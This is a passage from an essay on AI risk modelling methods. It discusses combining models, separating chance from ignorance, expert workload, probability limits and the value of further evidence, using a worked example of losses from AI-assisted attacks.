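Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging models as weather forecasters do, giving more weight to those that predict better. Forecasters can calculate the weights from past forecasts, but nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe that way, so its weight would have to be a credence, as in the Analytica version of Carlsmith's argument. The outer loop could pick one model for each possible world. The modeller should also report each model's results separately, because an average can hide a large disagreement between them.

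The workshop paper's research priorities include methods for combining models and reporting their disagreements, but not the separation of chance from ignorance within a model.

### Is the extra work worth it?

The most practical objection is that experts have little time. SaferAI's human experts take up to a month of part-time work to complete one model. A model can have tens of inputs, many of which need an estimate at each of five levels of AI ability. Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of attack, so doubling the number of questions could make a study impossible.

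However, much of the inner loop needs no new answers. A computer could draw the number of successful attacks from the estimates SaferAI already collects. Modellers could ask about spread only where it matters most, such as for the size of losses or where a few attackers make many attempts. They could also ask only once per input, unless they expect AI to change the spread. SaferAI already saves time by not asking about AI's effect on steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without AI.

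A second objection is that putting numbers on ignorance makes it look like measurement. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) distinguish measuring a physical property, such as length, from measuring a lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Workshop participants also worried that detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. A chart with 1,000 smooth curves could easily have this effect.

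A single combined curve still depends on the guesses, but makes them harder to see. In the four-world example, a reader who disagrees with the 30% credence that benchmark skills carry over can replace it. With 10%, the average chance of losing $1 billion or more in a year falls from 14.1% to 8.3%, and with 50% it rises to 19.9%. If a regulator's limit is 15%, the average meets it as long as the credence is below about 33%. People may find it easier to discuss whether their credence is above or below a third than to defend an exact value.

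That only partly answers the objection, because nobody can check whether 30% was a good credence. The modeller should round the results and show how they change with different credences. In some cases, describing two or three possible worlds may be more honest than fitting a smooth distribution over thousands of them.

Often only the expected loss matters when comparing costs and benefits, if a dollar lost in a disaster counts the same as any other dollar. In the example, a defence that prevents 80% of losses would save an average of $149 million a year. It is worth buying for $100 million a year but not for $160 million, whether the $187 million expected loss comes from chance or ignorance.

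The expected loss alone doesn't show whether a risk meets a limit on the probability of a large loss. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) describes using such a limit for cancer risk, where analysts calculate the probability of cancer under each regulatory option and the decision maker chooses one that makes it acceptably low. In the example of the attacks, the limit is a 15% probability of losing at least $1 billion. Ordinary fraud that costs a steady $187 million a year would easily meet this limit, since the loss never reaches $1 billion. The attacks have the same expected loss but a 14.1% probability of causing a loss that large, so they would only just meet it.

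A limit like this should also specify how sure the regulator needs to be. The average is below 15%, but there is 30% credence that the chance is higher, so the attacks would fail a rule that required 90% confidence. Jackson and colleagues say that limits may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher or lower-bound estimates may be enough to decide which defences to fund first. Workshop participants thought many current methods may give only lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios.

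A single expected loss also can't show whether more evidence is worth paying for. Suppose the defence costs $160 million a year, and a study could settle whether benchmark skills carry over. The defence prevents an average of $384 million in losses if they do, for a net gain of $224 million, but only $49 million if they don't, which is less than it costs. Since we have 30% credence that skills carry over, the study is worth up to 0.3 × $224 million, or about $67 million, for the first year's decision alone. If the expected loss were $187 million whether or not skills carried over, the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

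SaferAI's single loop could support this kind of calculation if it drew each shared fact once per run and recorded the result. Simulating only one year per world is less suitable, because a funder needs the expected loss in each world to value a study, and one year's loss is a poor estimate of it.
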